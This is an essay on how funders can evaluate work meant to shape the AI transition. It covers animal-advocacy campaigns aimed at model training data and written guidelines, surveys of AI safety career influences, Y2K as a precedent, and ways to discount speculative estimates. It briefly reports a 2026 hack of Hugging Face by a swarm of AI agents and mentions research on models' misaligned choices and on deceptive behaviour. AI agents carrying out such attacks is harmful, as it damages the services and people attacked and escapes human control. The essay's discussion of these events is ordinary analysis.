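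Advocates could test this by listing 40 little-known practices and campaigning against 20 of them, chosen at random. Two years later, they could compare how new models treat the two groups. The comparison would miss any effect that spread from one practice to another, since a model that learned to avoid recommending camel rides might avoid recommending elephant rides too. But it would test an actual campaign, including its effect on journalists and Wikipedia editors, and it could find that the campaign had no effect on the models.

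A laboratory could also test how much all animal advocacy so far has changed the way models treat animals. Tice and colleagues reduced a model's misaligned choices from 45% to 31% by removing most discussion of AI from its training text. The laboratory could similarly train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text without any criticism of how people treat animals. If the two treated animals equally well after post-training, one more campaign would be unlikely to make a difference through the training data. If they differed greatly, a single campaign might still be far too small to matter. Each of the models trained by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of processor time, which is expensive for a charity but trivial for an AI company.

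### Written guidelines for models

Advocates can also try to influence the guidelines that companies write for their models. Changes to these guidelines are fairly easy to track, because companies publish documents such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). A charity could record the wording it asks for and check whether it appears in the next version.

Such documents already include norms that had nothing to do with AI. The 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution drew on the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to Hills, in *Anthropic Revamps Claude's AI Constitution to Address Potential Consciousness*. This is encouraging for people who set norms, although most norms are less famous than the UN declaration and may be less likely to be used this way.

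Companies may be reluctant to take sides on animal welfare. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Anthropic generally prefers broad principles to specific rules, so it might be more willing to adopt a general statement about avoiding harm than a rule about hens. Even a success might be temporary, since Anthropic's constitution for Claude is "likely to change in important ways" (quoted by thezvi in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*).

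New wording also has to change a model's behaviour. Outsiders can get some idea of its effect by adding the same sentence to a model's instructions. On the tractor test, one line about morality had a very large effect, but a few lines about the controls undid part of it. Training a model on a sentence might work better or worse than adding it to the instructions. A company could find out by training two models, one with the sentence in its guidelines and one without, and letting outsiders test both.

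### Norms that bind governments and companies

Such an experiment is impossible for laws and international agreements because nobody can rerun a negotiation as if an earlier treaty had never existed. Evidence that one norm led to another has to come from documents and interviews, which investigators can analyze using process tracing.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists "risk to non-human welfare" as a systemic risk, according to the travel-agent study by Brazilek and colleagues. Suppose a charity claims that its earlier campaigns for farm-animal laws led to this phrase. An investigator could look for a drafter's note that cites those laws, wording copied from them, and officials who worked on both the laws and the code.

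The main rival explanation is that the drafters had already decided to include animals and cited the older laws to justify it. People who write rules like to show that they are doing nothing unusual, so they often cite a precedent whether or not it influenced them. If the chance of a citation is 80% when the precedent mattered and 60% when it didn't, finding a citation raises an initial 20% probability that the precedent mattered to only 25%.

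Finding an unusual phrase from the farm-animal laws in the earliest private draft would be much better evidence, especially if the phrase made little sense in a document about AI. If the chance of finding it is 30% when the precedent mattered and 3% when it didn't, finding it raises the estimated probability that the precedent mattered from 20% to 71%. Evidence that the precedent changed someone's mind would also help, for instance if an official had opposed any mention of animals until a colleague pointed out that European law already protected them. People usually look for a justification after making up their minds, so the order of events matters. Dated emails are a more reliable record of that order than participants' memories years later.

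The fact that the same official worked on both documents is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. She may have supported the phrase because she had always cared about animals, in which case the earlier laws made no difference. The investigator should ask whether the earlier work gave her knowledge or authority she would otherwise have lacked.

If the first draft mentioned animals and nobody involved in writing it had heard of the campaigns or the laws, the charity should accept that it probably had no influence. Even if the charity did influence the wording, the wording may not matter, because the code encourages companies to evaluate systemic risks but doesn't require any particular test. An investigator could check by reading the companies' safety reports over the next two years and counting how many companies assess the risk to animals, and how many change a model because of what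 they find.

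## Retrospective evaluation of past capacity-building

Retrospective evaluation means judging, after some results are in, what past work contributed to them. Tracing a phrase in the European code back to a charity's campaign is one example. Capacity-building is harder to judge this way because nobody said in advance exactly what the people and money would be for, and nobody has yet used a pandemic agency in an AI emergency. The nearest thing to a track record is the effort, over more than a decade, to gather people who worried about AI before there was much for them to do.

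The number of people working full-time on reducing the risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. Donors gave about $9 million for AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, while Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025. 80,000 Hours credits much of the growth in staff to deliberate recruiting and training, and some of it to public interest in AI, but it has a stake in this question because it gives career advice. The totals are consistent with either explanation, since ChatGPT came out in the middle of this period.

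In July 2026 OpenAI used some of this capacity after a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that one of the two key organisations OpenAI brought in was Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving helped to start and still funds.

An evaluator would first look up what the funder hoped Redwood would achieve and whether that included anything like this. They would then find out whom OpenAI would have called if Redwood hadn't existed, and whether that group would have done as well. It would also help to look at a similar hack in which nobody like Redwood took part. Finally, somebody other than Redwood, OpenAI or the funder should judge whether the help made any difference. Until then, the story shows that the capacity was there when a company wanted it,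 which is more than most capacity-builders can show, but it doesn't show that the capacity improved the outcome.

### Asking people what influenced them

In 2020 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, surveyed people in AI safety, biosecurity and related fields whose careers it considered especially valuable. It invited 242 people on the recommendation of advisers, offering each $200 to complete a questionnaire that probably took about three hours, and 217 responded. Respondents first listed whatever had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background, and chose the top four. After that, they saw a list of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places and said how much each had helped or hindered them.

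The list changed the answers a lot. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents saw the list, but 13th or 15th when they named influences unprompted. It told readers that they should perhaps mostly ignore its high rankings, because respondents knew who was asking and may have credited it for other organisations it funded. In a sample of 50 respondents, about 20% named something as one of the top four influences on their lives, but then chose a different item over it when shown the list. Open Philanthropy suspects that people asked whether an organisation helped them sometimes answer whether they like it instead.

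The survey did change the funder's mind about how much efforts differ in importance. The funder had thought it plausible that a few were more than 100 times as important as the others, but the highest-scoring item on the list received only about 40 times as many points as the lowest-scoring. The scoring may partly explain this. "Helped me a lot" counted for ten points and "slightly helped" for one, so a respondent could give a book that changed their life only ten times as many points as a slightly helpful website.

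Coefficient Giving ran a similar survey in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a member of the team that makes these grants, reports that 60% of respondents, without seeing a list, named something the team was funding among their top four influences. University groups were named most often, by 82 of the 329 respondents (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours, named by 66 (20%). The post warns that the team found some respondents through the organisations it was evaluating. It also openly argues for more capacity-building.

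Fourteen respondents named the writings of Peter Singer, a philosopher best known for his arguments about animals and global poverty. The author also thinks that before 2023, many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than directly. A movement that had built much of its following on global poverty therefore supplied a good part of the staff for work on AI. This is some of the best evidence that capacity built for one purpose can serve another. But these people changed fields because others in the movement persuaded them that AI mattered more. They brought mainly their motivation, whereas an outbreak investigator who helps in an AI emergency would have to bring useful skills.

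### The people nobody surveyed

Both surveys mostly covered people who had already gone into this work or seemed likely to. If 1,000 students had joined university groups, the 82 who named one would be 8% of them, which would be a remarkable success, but if 50,000 had joined, they would be only 0.2%. The author doesn't give the number who joined, so a reader can't work out how often joining led to this work.

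Retrospective evaluations also miss people who tried and gave up. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that it tended not to survey people who had been around early and hadn't done anything impressive since. Organisations that closed have nobody to fill in questionnaires. INCLUDE, a policy research platform, describes the same difficulty in advocacy, where most continuing efforts have built on earlier successes and discarded the failures. An evaluator who looks only at what still exists will overestimate how often past work succeeded.

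Epidemiologists often start with people who already have a disease, and they deal with this problem by asking the same questions of similar people who don't have it. A funder could match each AI safety researcher with someone who took the same degree at the same university in the same year but went into finance. Suppose 40% of the researchers and 10% of the financiers had belonged to a student group. The odds of membership would then be six times higher for the researchers (0.4/0.6) than for the financiers (0.1/0.9). If 40% of the financiers had also belonged, it would be hard to believe that the student groups had influenced the researchers, even if the researchers remembered them fondly.

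Even a sixfold difference might arise because the students who joined already cared about AI. Programmes that turn people away could avoid this problem by choosing among borderline applicants by lottery, but none of the 17 programmes in the audit described earlier has published data on any comparison group.

Memory is another source of error. People who know how their careers turned out tend to remember the events that seem to have led there and forget the ones that pointed elsewhere. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, recalls being fairly sure he would go into finance and nearly accepting a job at Jane Street, a trading firm. He credits a call with 80,000 Hours, among other things, for changing his plans. An evaluator could check such memories against emails and application forms from the time. If nearly everyone entering a programme had already written on their application that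 they intended to work on AI safety, the programme probably changed fewer careers than its graduates believe.

Some influences only speed things up. Catherine Brewer, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, guesses that having people around in Oxford who already thought about AI safety saved perhaps six months. Six months is a little over 1% of a 40-year career, so crediting the Oxford group with the whole career would exaggerate its effect 80-fold. But if the most important decisions about AI fall within the next five years, six months is a tenth of the time available.

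### Several claims to one success

Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He says it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", the fellowship where he developed the idea and met some of his first staff. He also credits people who got him interested in AI safety, grants that let him start researching, people who urged him to found an organisation, and the donors who funded it.

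All of these may have been necessary. If three different funders paid for the fellowship, the grants and the start-up costs, each could truthfully say that Apollo wouldn't exist without its money, and adding up their claims would count Apollo three times. The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose either a student group or a careers adviser would have been enough to bring someone into the field. Removing either one would have changed nothing, so each appears to have had no effect, even though the person wouldn't have entered the field without at least one of them.

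Open Philanthropy sometimes divided the credit, most often 50/50, when a respondent named two influences. This keeps the total at 100%, but the shares are arbitrary, and a funder can't learn from them what would have happened without its money. A funder would do better to start from the decision it has to make. Coefficient Giving supports MATS and many of the organisations around it. To judge its spending as a whole, it should imagine the field without any of its grants, and count Apollo once. To decide whether to renew its grant to MATS, it should imagine the field without MATS but with its other grants in place.

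### Judging advocates instead of campaigns

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt (2011), in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, go further and argue that single political projects are almost impossible to evaluate. They compare two American campaigns. Supporters of health care reform spent decades on research, coalition-building and lobbying, and in 2010 Congress passed the Affordable Care Act. Supporters of a cap on carbon emissions used many of the same methods for over a decade, with help from a former vice president and his Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the floor of the Senate. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck. An evaluator who studied only the first campaign would probably have recommended its methods to everyone.

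They also distrust interim goals, which are the basis of the foundation's plan for its disease-surveillance network. A victory in one state may be a fluke. A modest law may convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem, or it may mobilize opponents. A cause can also make no progress for decades and then succeed abruptly. A funder with a three-year target would have given up on ending the ban on openly gay people in the American armed forces, which Congress repealed in 2010 after years of quiet persuasion and litigation.

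They advise funders to spread their money over many organisations, judge all the grants together over as long a period as possible, and evaluate the advocates themselves. A good organisation notices when the politics has changed and adapts. High staff turnover may be a good sign if the people who leave take their training to more influential places. To learn which organisations others listen to, an evaluator has to know the people involved, because rivals may judge each other too harshly, friends are likely to be too generous, and everybody has a reason to exaggerate their own importance.

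This advice suits capacity-building for the AI transition, since nobody knows which capacities it will require. But an advocate's record is only limited evidence of skill. Suppose a skilled organisation wins 10% of its campaigns and a mediocre one wins 5%. After ten campaigns, the skilled one has a 65% chance of at least one victory and the mediocre one has a 40% chance. Knowing that an organisation has won at least once should therefore raise a funder's estimate that it is skilled from 50% to only 62%. Three or more victories would be much better evidence. But about two in 200 mediocre organisations would win that often by luck, and a funder is likely to hear about those two.

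The evaluator's judgement is also hard to check. Anyone close enough to advocates to get honest answers from them may also have become their friend. A funder could reduce this problem by having evaluators record which organisations they expect to be influential in five years, then scoring those predictions for accuracy.

Professional evaluators have objected to the view that they can do little to evaluate advocacy. One replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that evaluators can get advocates to spell out their assumptions about how change will happen, then check later which one was wrong. *Evaluation of public policy advocacy* (2014) describes a systematic evaluation of a business advocacy programme in Tanzania, and argues that both the process and the outcome of advocacy can be evaluated. Looking back in Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles says he isn't "a complete measurement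 nihilist" and wants organisations to measure whatever helps them improve, but he still thinks people almost always read too much into political success.

How far the argument applies depends on the work. Detecting viruses in sewage is much more like running a clinic than passing a law, so if the foundation's laboratories miss their targets, that is real evidence of failure. An animal charity trying to get a sentence into a company's guidelines for its AI models is in the position Teles and Schmitt describe, so one refusal is weak evidence of whether the charity is any good.

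### The year-2000 problem

Work to prevent a disaster is especially hard to judge afterwards, because if it succeeds, nothing happens. The best-known example is the year-2000 problem, or Y2K. To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 many computers might have read the date as 1 January 1900. People feared power cuts, lost bank records and grounded aircraft. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion finding and correcting the errors, although Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, says there is little good evidence for this figure.

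Very little went wrong when the date changed to 2000. Ticket machines jammed on some Australian buses, and a video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years. Quiggin, in *Y2K*, recalls that everyone then claimed victory, with officials saying that the repairs had worked and sceptics saying that there had never been much to repair. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which had coordinated work in more than 170 countries, called the effort a success but conceded that the full extent of the threat "will never be known".

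In *The Y2K scare* (2004), the Australian economist John Quiggin argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. He had published sceptical newspaper articles in 1998 and 1999, so hindsight doesn't explain his view. He also thinks the evidence was available in time. Gartner, a consultancy, had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999 and the rest in 2000. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin concludes that the best estimate of such failures in 2000 was zero, even without further repairs.

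This is a good use of a leading indicator, but it proves less than he suggests. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been three, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none, and the expected number for 2000 would have been five or six. The quiet year also came after extensive repair work. The quiet year was a better reason to stop spending in late 1999 than to regret earlier spending.

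Martyn Thomas, who led the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K work, believes that the repairs prevented serious failures. His strongest evidence comes from tests in which engineers set clocks forward. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. When a Swedish utility did it at a nuclear plant, the computers shut down the reactor. These tests show fairly directly what would have happened without repairs, which a survey or a comparison between countries cannot do.

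Other tests of this kind were reassuring. Kraft, the food company, examined 832 industrial controllers. Only 83 used dates, and about three of those would have had trouble in 2000. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), forecasts had put the failure rate for chips built into machines at 2% to 3%, but tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The committee still judged that the United States had been right to spend about $100 billion. Most of that money had probably been spent by the time the better estimate was available.

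### What a comparison between countries can settle

Some countries prepared for Y2K much more than others. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and a British business group told travellers to avoid the country. Much of Eastern Europe did even less. None of these countries had serious disruptions, and Quiggin takes this as strong evidence that the richer English-speaking countries had overreacted.

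The International Y2K Cooperation Center replied that the gap in spending was smaller than it looked. It divided each country's spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, a rough measure of how many computer systems the country had.

| Country | Y2K spending in 1999 per telephone line |
|---|---|
| Sweden | $318 |
| United States | $195 |
| Italy | $97 |
| Venezuela | $38 |
| Bulgaria | $2 |

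These figures cover only 1999, when Italy spent half as much per line as the United States. That is too much to count as ignoring the problem. But the United States spent only $34 billion that year, out of a total that the Senate committee estimated at roughly $100 billion, or about $580 per line. If Italy, which started late, did nearly all its spending in 1999, the United States spent closer to six times as much per line in total, and Quiggin's comparison is stronger than the Center allowed.

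Differences in exposure make such comparisons harder. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) points out that poorer countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke. Quiggin replies that this can't explain Italy, where computers were widely used, and that less advanced countries should have had more of the old software that caused the trouble.

The work of one country also protected others. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* argues that countries that did little were safe because suppliers had sent corrected software worldwide. Good automatic tools also cut the price of repairs from an estimated $1 or $2 per line of code in 1996 to a few cents. Quiggin objects that experts had insisted on checking vast numbers of devices one by one, and Italy could not have used the results of checks done elsewhere. If Italy could rely on other countries'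 work, he adds, Australia should have done the same.

He has a point about Australia, but not every country could have waited for others to correct the software. Suppose each country would have had 100 serious failures without any repairs. American repairs cut the number in the United States to 5, and the corrected software they produced cut Italy's to 10. Comparing the two countries would put the benefit at 5 failures, although the repairs had prevented 95 in the United States and 90 in Italy. The comparison would measure what a country gained by doing more than Italy while others paid for the corrections. That is useful to a finance minister, but it doesn't show what would have happened if every country had done as little as Italy.

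The data on failures were poor too, as they were for deaths in the COVID-19 studies. The Senate committee noticed that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, had reported no incidents to the official website, even though reliable news services had reported some. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, said that many people overseas were simply embarrassed, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Some errors were serious and hard to spot. A program used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages from January 2000 and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong assessments of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff found out only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of such births. Still, no government could have hidden a national blackout, so missing reports can't explain why the predicted collapse of unprepared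 countries wasn't seen.

A comparison within one country removes some of these difficulties. Surveys had found many of the 23 million small businesses in the United States unready, but small businesses reported few failures. The official explanation was that small firms fix such failures quickly and don't tell anyone. Quiggin answers that if so, waiting for a failure and then fixing it was also the right strategy for most systems in large organisations. This is convincing for a payroll program but much less so for air traffic control. Small firms also tended to have simpler systems, and many presumably ran standard software that its makers had already corrected.

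The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Thomas accepts that suppliers exaggerated the threat and forced customers into unnecessary upgrades, while Quiggin accepts that the work prevented some relatively minor problems. A moderate amount of repair to critical systems was probably well worth doing and a large part of the rest probably was not, but nobody can say how large. Companies could have found out by leaving a random sample of unimportant systems unrepaired and counting how many failed. Australia's effort cost an estimated A$12 billion, but the official report on it was 17 pages long and didn't compare costs with benefits. Quiggin thinks the incentives explain this. An official who recommended waiting would have been blamed for any failure, while one who overspent could always say that the spending had prevented failures.

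A similar claim to the one about pandemic agencies and AI was made about Y2K. In February 2000, the Senate committee predicted that the networks built for Y2K would help protect infrastructure from other threats. For the first time, emergency managers in all 50 states had been on duty at the same time and in direct contact with the federal agency. Some journalists later wrote that this had been a useful rehearsal for the attacks of September 11, 2001. An investigator could search the records of that day for contact lists, backup sites or procedures that dated from Y2K, and check whether agencies that prepared thoroughly in 1999 did better than others. The committee's prediction deserves more weight than the articles because it was made a year and a half before the attacks.

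### Large effects that may be harmful

Even proof that early capacity-building had a large effect on AI would not show that the effect was good. People who warned that AI could become extremely powerful were also telling ambitious engineers and investors about its potential. Founders who said they were worried about the dangers started both OpenAI and Anthropic, which now compete to build the most capable systems. Safety researchers helped develop training on human feedback, which made chatbots better behaved and also much easier to sell.

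The funder's surveys can't settle this. In the 2020 survey, OpenAI was among the highest-scoring influences after Open Philanthropy weighted each answer by its own estimate of how valuable the respondent's career would be. This was largely because OpenAI's employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased the good they would do. The survey took place before a group of them left to found Anthropic. Someone who thinks OpenAI started a dangerous race would count the same careers as harmful. Respondents could say that an influence had hindered them, and such answers made up less than 10% of the points for all but a few influences. But the question was about obstacles to their own good work, so people who were doing harm without knowing it had no reason to report the influences that led them to it.

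Coefficient Giving's post acknowledges that capacity-building can misrepresent important ideas, put off potential sympathizers, or give power to people who do damage. It mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and large donor to effective altruism who went to prison for fraud. The author's best guess is that the benefits have been much larger, but this is an overall impression, and the post leaves out most of the opposing arguments. One commenter hoped that recent recruiting would not produce many new employees for AI companies, and called that "a plus not a minus".

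The favourable view is that AI was coming anyway, because computing power was getting cheaper and large companies had strong commercial reasons to use it, and that the movement added people who look for dangers and can help in an emergency, as Redwood did. The unfavourable view is that a few hundred believers had a large influence in the early years, when hardly anyone else took general AI seriously, and that they brought the AI race forward by years while producing safety research that may not be good enough. Someone who expects AI to cure many diseases might accept the unfavourable account and still welcome AI's earlier arrival.

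Freely available AI models match the best proprietary ones after about eight months, as an earlier section mentioned, which could mean that without the leading companies, progress would have been only eight months behind. But followers learn from leaders, just as late starters on Y2K used corrections that others had paid for, so the gap doesn't show how long the followers would have taken alone. Dated letters between founders and their first investors would be better evidence of whether the movement sped up AI progress. It probably did if the letters show that fear of somebody else's AI persuaded people to start or fund a company, and probably didn't if the investors cared only about profit and the founders would have gone ahead regardless.

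Evaluators can also track the work that a programme's participants go on to do, which an annual report that only counts placements would miss. Suppose a programme places ten graduates, seven in safety research and three in teams that make AI models more capable. If each safety researcher lowers the risk by one unit and each of the others raises it by two, the programme has done slightly more good than harm (7 − 6 = 1). If each of the others raises it by three, the programme has done net harm (7 − 9 = −2), and doubling its budget would double that harm.

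Non-AI work can backfire too. A faulty Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process any satellite intelligence for two and a half hours at the start of 2000. An Australian utility replaced its systems so badly that it couldn't send out accurate bills, ran out of money and had to be rescued by the state government. Thomas complains that people now cite Y2K as a reason to ignore other expert warnings, such as those about climate change. If the foundation's network raised several false alarms about AI, ministers might ignore a real one. A survey of the network's duty officers would be unlikely to reveal this, so the foundation should also ask the officials who received the alarms, and anyone who left the network because they thought it was doing harm.

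## Acting on claims that remain untested

Nobody can find out in advance whether a warning sent over the foundation's alert network will make the AI transition go better, but the foundation will have to decide whether to renew the network's first grant when it runs out. Suppose $10 million would pay for either several more years of the network or childhood vaccinations. To use invented numbers, the staff estimate that the vaccinations would do 100 units of good and that the network would do 60 by catching epidemics early. They also estimate that the network would do another 500 by improving the AI transition, although this figure is mostly guesswork.

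### Three ways to decide

The foundation could accept the estimate as it stands, which gives the network 560 units and the vaccinations 100. Greaves and MacAskill defend this kind of reasoning in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), a revised version of the draft that Masrani attacked. They admit that no hard evidence shows how much good AI safety spending does, so they use figures they consider very cautious. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1% and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes.

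Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with the complaint that these numbers are arbitrary. But they argue that someone would have to hold several extreme opinions at once to conclude that bed nets save more lives per dollar, and they think that combination is unreasonable. For example, if only 10¹⁴ people are still to come, the chance of catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion reduces that chance by 0.001%, then AI safety would save 0.001 lives per $100, compared with 0.025 for bed nets.

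They also answer the worry that the effects of any action fade with time. Most effects do fade, but an action can have a lasting effect if it helps determine which of several very stable states the world ends up in, such as human extinction or permanent rule by an AI. If the AI transition leads to such a state, even a disease network that slightly affects the transition could matter for a very long time.

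The best argument for using the estimate is that the foundation can't avoid making one. If it chooses the vaccinations, it acts as if the network's AI benefit were worth less than 40 units. But if funders always accept the highest guess, advocates have no reason to check their guesses.

A more sceptical funder could discount the estimate because the evidence for it is weak. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). In his example, you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you also make a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Treating both estimates alike implies that you should let the child drown and give the $1,000 to research.

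Finally, the foundation could ignore the AI benefit and compare 60 units with 100. Chugg comes close to this position in *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, where he argues that focusing on the long term destroys the means of making progress. Lizka and West would do much the same by default. One advantage of this approach is that people can count vaccinated children and correct their mistakes. Another is that organisations have no motive to invent a connection with AI.

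However, assigning these claims zero value is also an estimate, and a very confident one. If two disease programmes did equal direct good but only one taught officials to handle unfamiliar emergencies, it would be strange not to prefer that one at least slightly. A funder who ignores AI-transition claims still has to think about AI, because AI may change how long the direct benefits last, as with the Polish egg pledges.

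The network beats the vaccinations if its AI benefit is worth more than 40 units, which is 8% of the staff's estimate of 500. The staff therefore need to decide only whether the benefit is still worth more than 40 units after they discount their estimate for uncertainty. They don't need to settle whether the right figure is 500 or 400.

### How to discount an estimate

Karnofsky combines the estimate with a prior, meaning what you would have expected of such a project before seeing the estimate. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, did something similar by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all with the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews would then score 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would score 4.70. The second beer ranks higher because more reviews support its score.

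For a grant, the formula is:

adjusted estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

The prior variance measures how much the true effects of such projects differ, and the error variance measures how far estimates of this kind tend to be from the truth. Both are squared standard deviations. Suppose the staff expect the average disease project to have no effect on the AI transition, with a standard deviation of 100 units, and their estimate of 500 units has an error with a standard deviation of 500. Then w = 100² / (100² + 500²), or about 3.8%, so the AI benefit counts for only about 19 units. The table shows how the result depends on the quality of the estimate.

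| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted AI benefit | Network's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 400 | 460 |
| 100 | 50% | 250 | 310 |
| 300 | 10% | 50 | 110 |
| 500 | 3.8% | 19 | 79 |

This adjustment also answers Chugg's complaint that a defender can always add more zeros, because the foundation should expect less benefit from a bigger claim with no better evidence. If an advocate claims a benefit of 5,000 units instead of 500, and the likely error grows in proportion, the adjusted benefit falls from 19 units to 2.

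But the result depends heavily on the prior. If the staff thought the true effects of such projects had a standard deviation of 200 units instead of 100, the guess in the last row would count for 69 units, and the network would rank first with 129. GiveWell acknowledges that it is hard to justify any particular prior for charities, because it isn't clear which other projects to compare them with. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results?* adds that the method relies on true effects varying about as much as the errors do. If a few projects are enormously better than the rest, a high estimate may need a much smaller discount.

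### How the discount grows with time

David Bernard, who had tested the surrogate index on the Colombian trials, later used the same method to measure how quickly forecasts get worse. Writing for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, he applied it to eight trials of programmes such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy in poorer countries, making predictions up to 20 years ahead.

Some results are harder to predict than others, so Bernard compared predictions of the same result from different distances. For example, he could predict the effect of deworming on income after ten years from either two or six years of data. After correcting for a tendency to underestimate benefits, he found that the average squared error grew by 0.0009 for each additional year. (He measured effects in standard deviations, so that he could compare income with, say, height.) For the prior, he used a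 mean of zero and a variance of 0.054, which was how much the true effects varied in the trials. The weight on a prediction t years ahead is then:

w = 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.0009t)

The prior variance stays the same while the error variance grows, so a more distant prediction gets less weight. It gets 75% after 20 years and about 38% after 100. In Bernard's preferred estimate, the weight falls to 10% after 561 years and 1% after 6,168. (The rounded figures above give slightly shorter times.) A funder should therefore count a prediction that a programme will do 100 units of good in a given year as 10 units if that year is 561 years away, and as 1 unit if it is 6,168 years away.

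Bernard warns that these numbers are very uncertain. The increase in error was not statistically significant, so the data are consistent with no increase. He had at most 20 years of data and calls it a "heroic assumption" that the trend continues indefinitely. The weight could reach 10% after 68 years if the growth in errors speeds up, or after 13,276 years if it slows. The trials may also have been unusually predictable, because researchers tend to follow up programmes that looked promising early on.

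The prior is debatable too. If the variation in true effects grows over time as fast as the errors do, the discount doesn't grow. One reader thought the variation was more likely to shrink, since our actions probably matter less in ten million years than in ten, which would make the discount steeper. Bernard also assumed bell-shaped distributions for convenience, although many people expect AI to go either very well or very badly.

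### When the problem is novelty

If the AI transition is five years away, Bernard's formula gives the foundation's estimate a weight of 92%, which hardly discounts it. But the formula assumes that a prediction zero years ahead has no error. That is reasonable when predicting next year's income from this year's, but not for the AI transition, because even if the transition began tomorrow, nobody would know how much a disease network would help.

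The foundation therefore has to add another source of error, n, for novelty:

w = 0.054 / (0.054 + n + 0.0009t)

If errors due to novelty are typically three times as large as the true effects, then n is nine times the prior variance, or 0.486, and the weight at five years falls from 92% to about 10%. Novelty alone would then justify as large a discount as waiting more than 500 years. Nobody has measured n for claims about the AI transition, but errors this large would not be surprising.

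The foundation can roughly estimate n from past shocks by checking how much less accurately responses to past epidemics predict responses to cyberattacks than responses to other epidemics. The actual value is probably larger, because the AI transition may differ more from a cyberattack than a cyberattack does from an epidemic. Experience of AI emergencies may reduce n, but it can't shorten the wait until the year 2600.

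Funding many projects only partly reduces this error. If skills from disease work turn out to be useless in AI emergencies, estimates for twenty similar networks will all be too high. The formula also assumes that estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, but organisations that want AI-related money have a reason to exaggerate. If the staff think such estimates are usually double the truth, they should halve the 500 before applying any weight. They would have to guess the size of this correction, because they would not have the real results that let Bernard correct his predictions.

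### When nobody knows whether the effect is good or bad

If the prior mean is zero, discounting shrinks a positive estimate but never makes it negative. But the network could make the AI transition worse, for example by raising false alarms, just as early efforts to make AI safer may have backfired.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two forms of this problem in *Cluelessness* (2016). A trip to the shops may change who meets whom, and so who is born centuries from now, but there is no more reason to expect this to be good than bad, so it is reasonable to ignore it. She calls this simple cluelessness. The foundation faces what she calls complex cluelessness, in which there are specific reasons to expect good effects and specific reasons to expect bad ones, but no obvious way to weigh them against each other.

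Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, shows that ambiguous evidence can make it hard to justify a preference even for bed nets. Saving children may increase the population, or it may reduce it by reassuring parents that they can have fewer children. A larger population may damage the environment, but it may also produce more inventions. Mogensen suggests that when evidence is this ambiguous, a reasonable person may hold several assignments of probabilities instead of one. Under the maximality rule, that person must prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every one of those assignments. Someone who wanted only to do the most good could then choose the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends an average of about $7,500 to grant a sick child's wish, over bed nets.

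In the foundation's case, suppose reasonable estimates of the AI effect range from −300 to +500 units. The network's total then ranges from −240 to +560, and the staff have no reason to prefer either the network or the vaccinations. If they give the AI effect a weight of 10%, the total ranges from 30 to 110, which still includes values above and below the vaccinations' 100. A heavier discount would favour the vaccinations, but only because the staff had chosen a prior in which harms and benefits balance. Someone who is clueless in Mogensen's sense would say the staff had no grounds for choosing that prior. Ignoring the AI effect doesn't solve the problem, because vaccinations also have unpredictable long-run effects.

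The main reply is that a judgement can be very difficult without being impossible. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) points out that Greaves herself conceded that simply estimating the probabilities and choosing the best option "may in the end be the correct" response. Greaves and MacAskill later argued that it is too pessimistic to think AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. Their argument gives less support to building a disease network, because such a network isn't designed to make AI safer.

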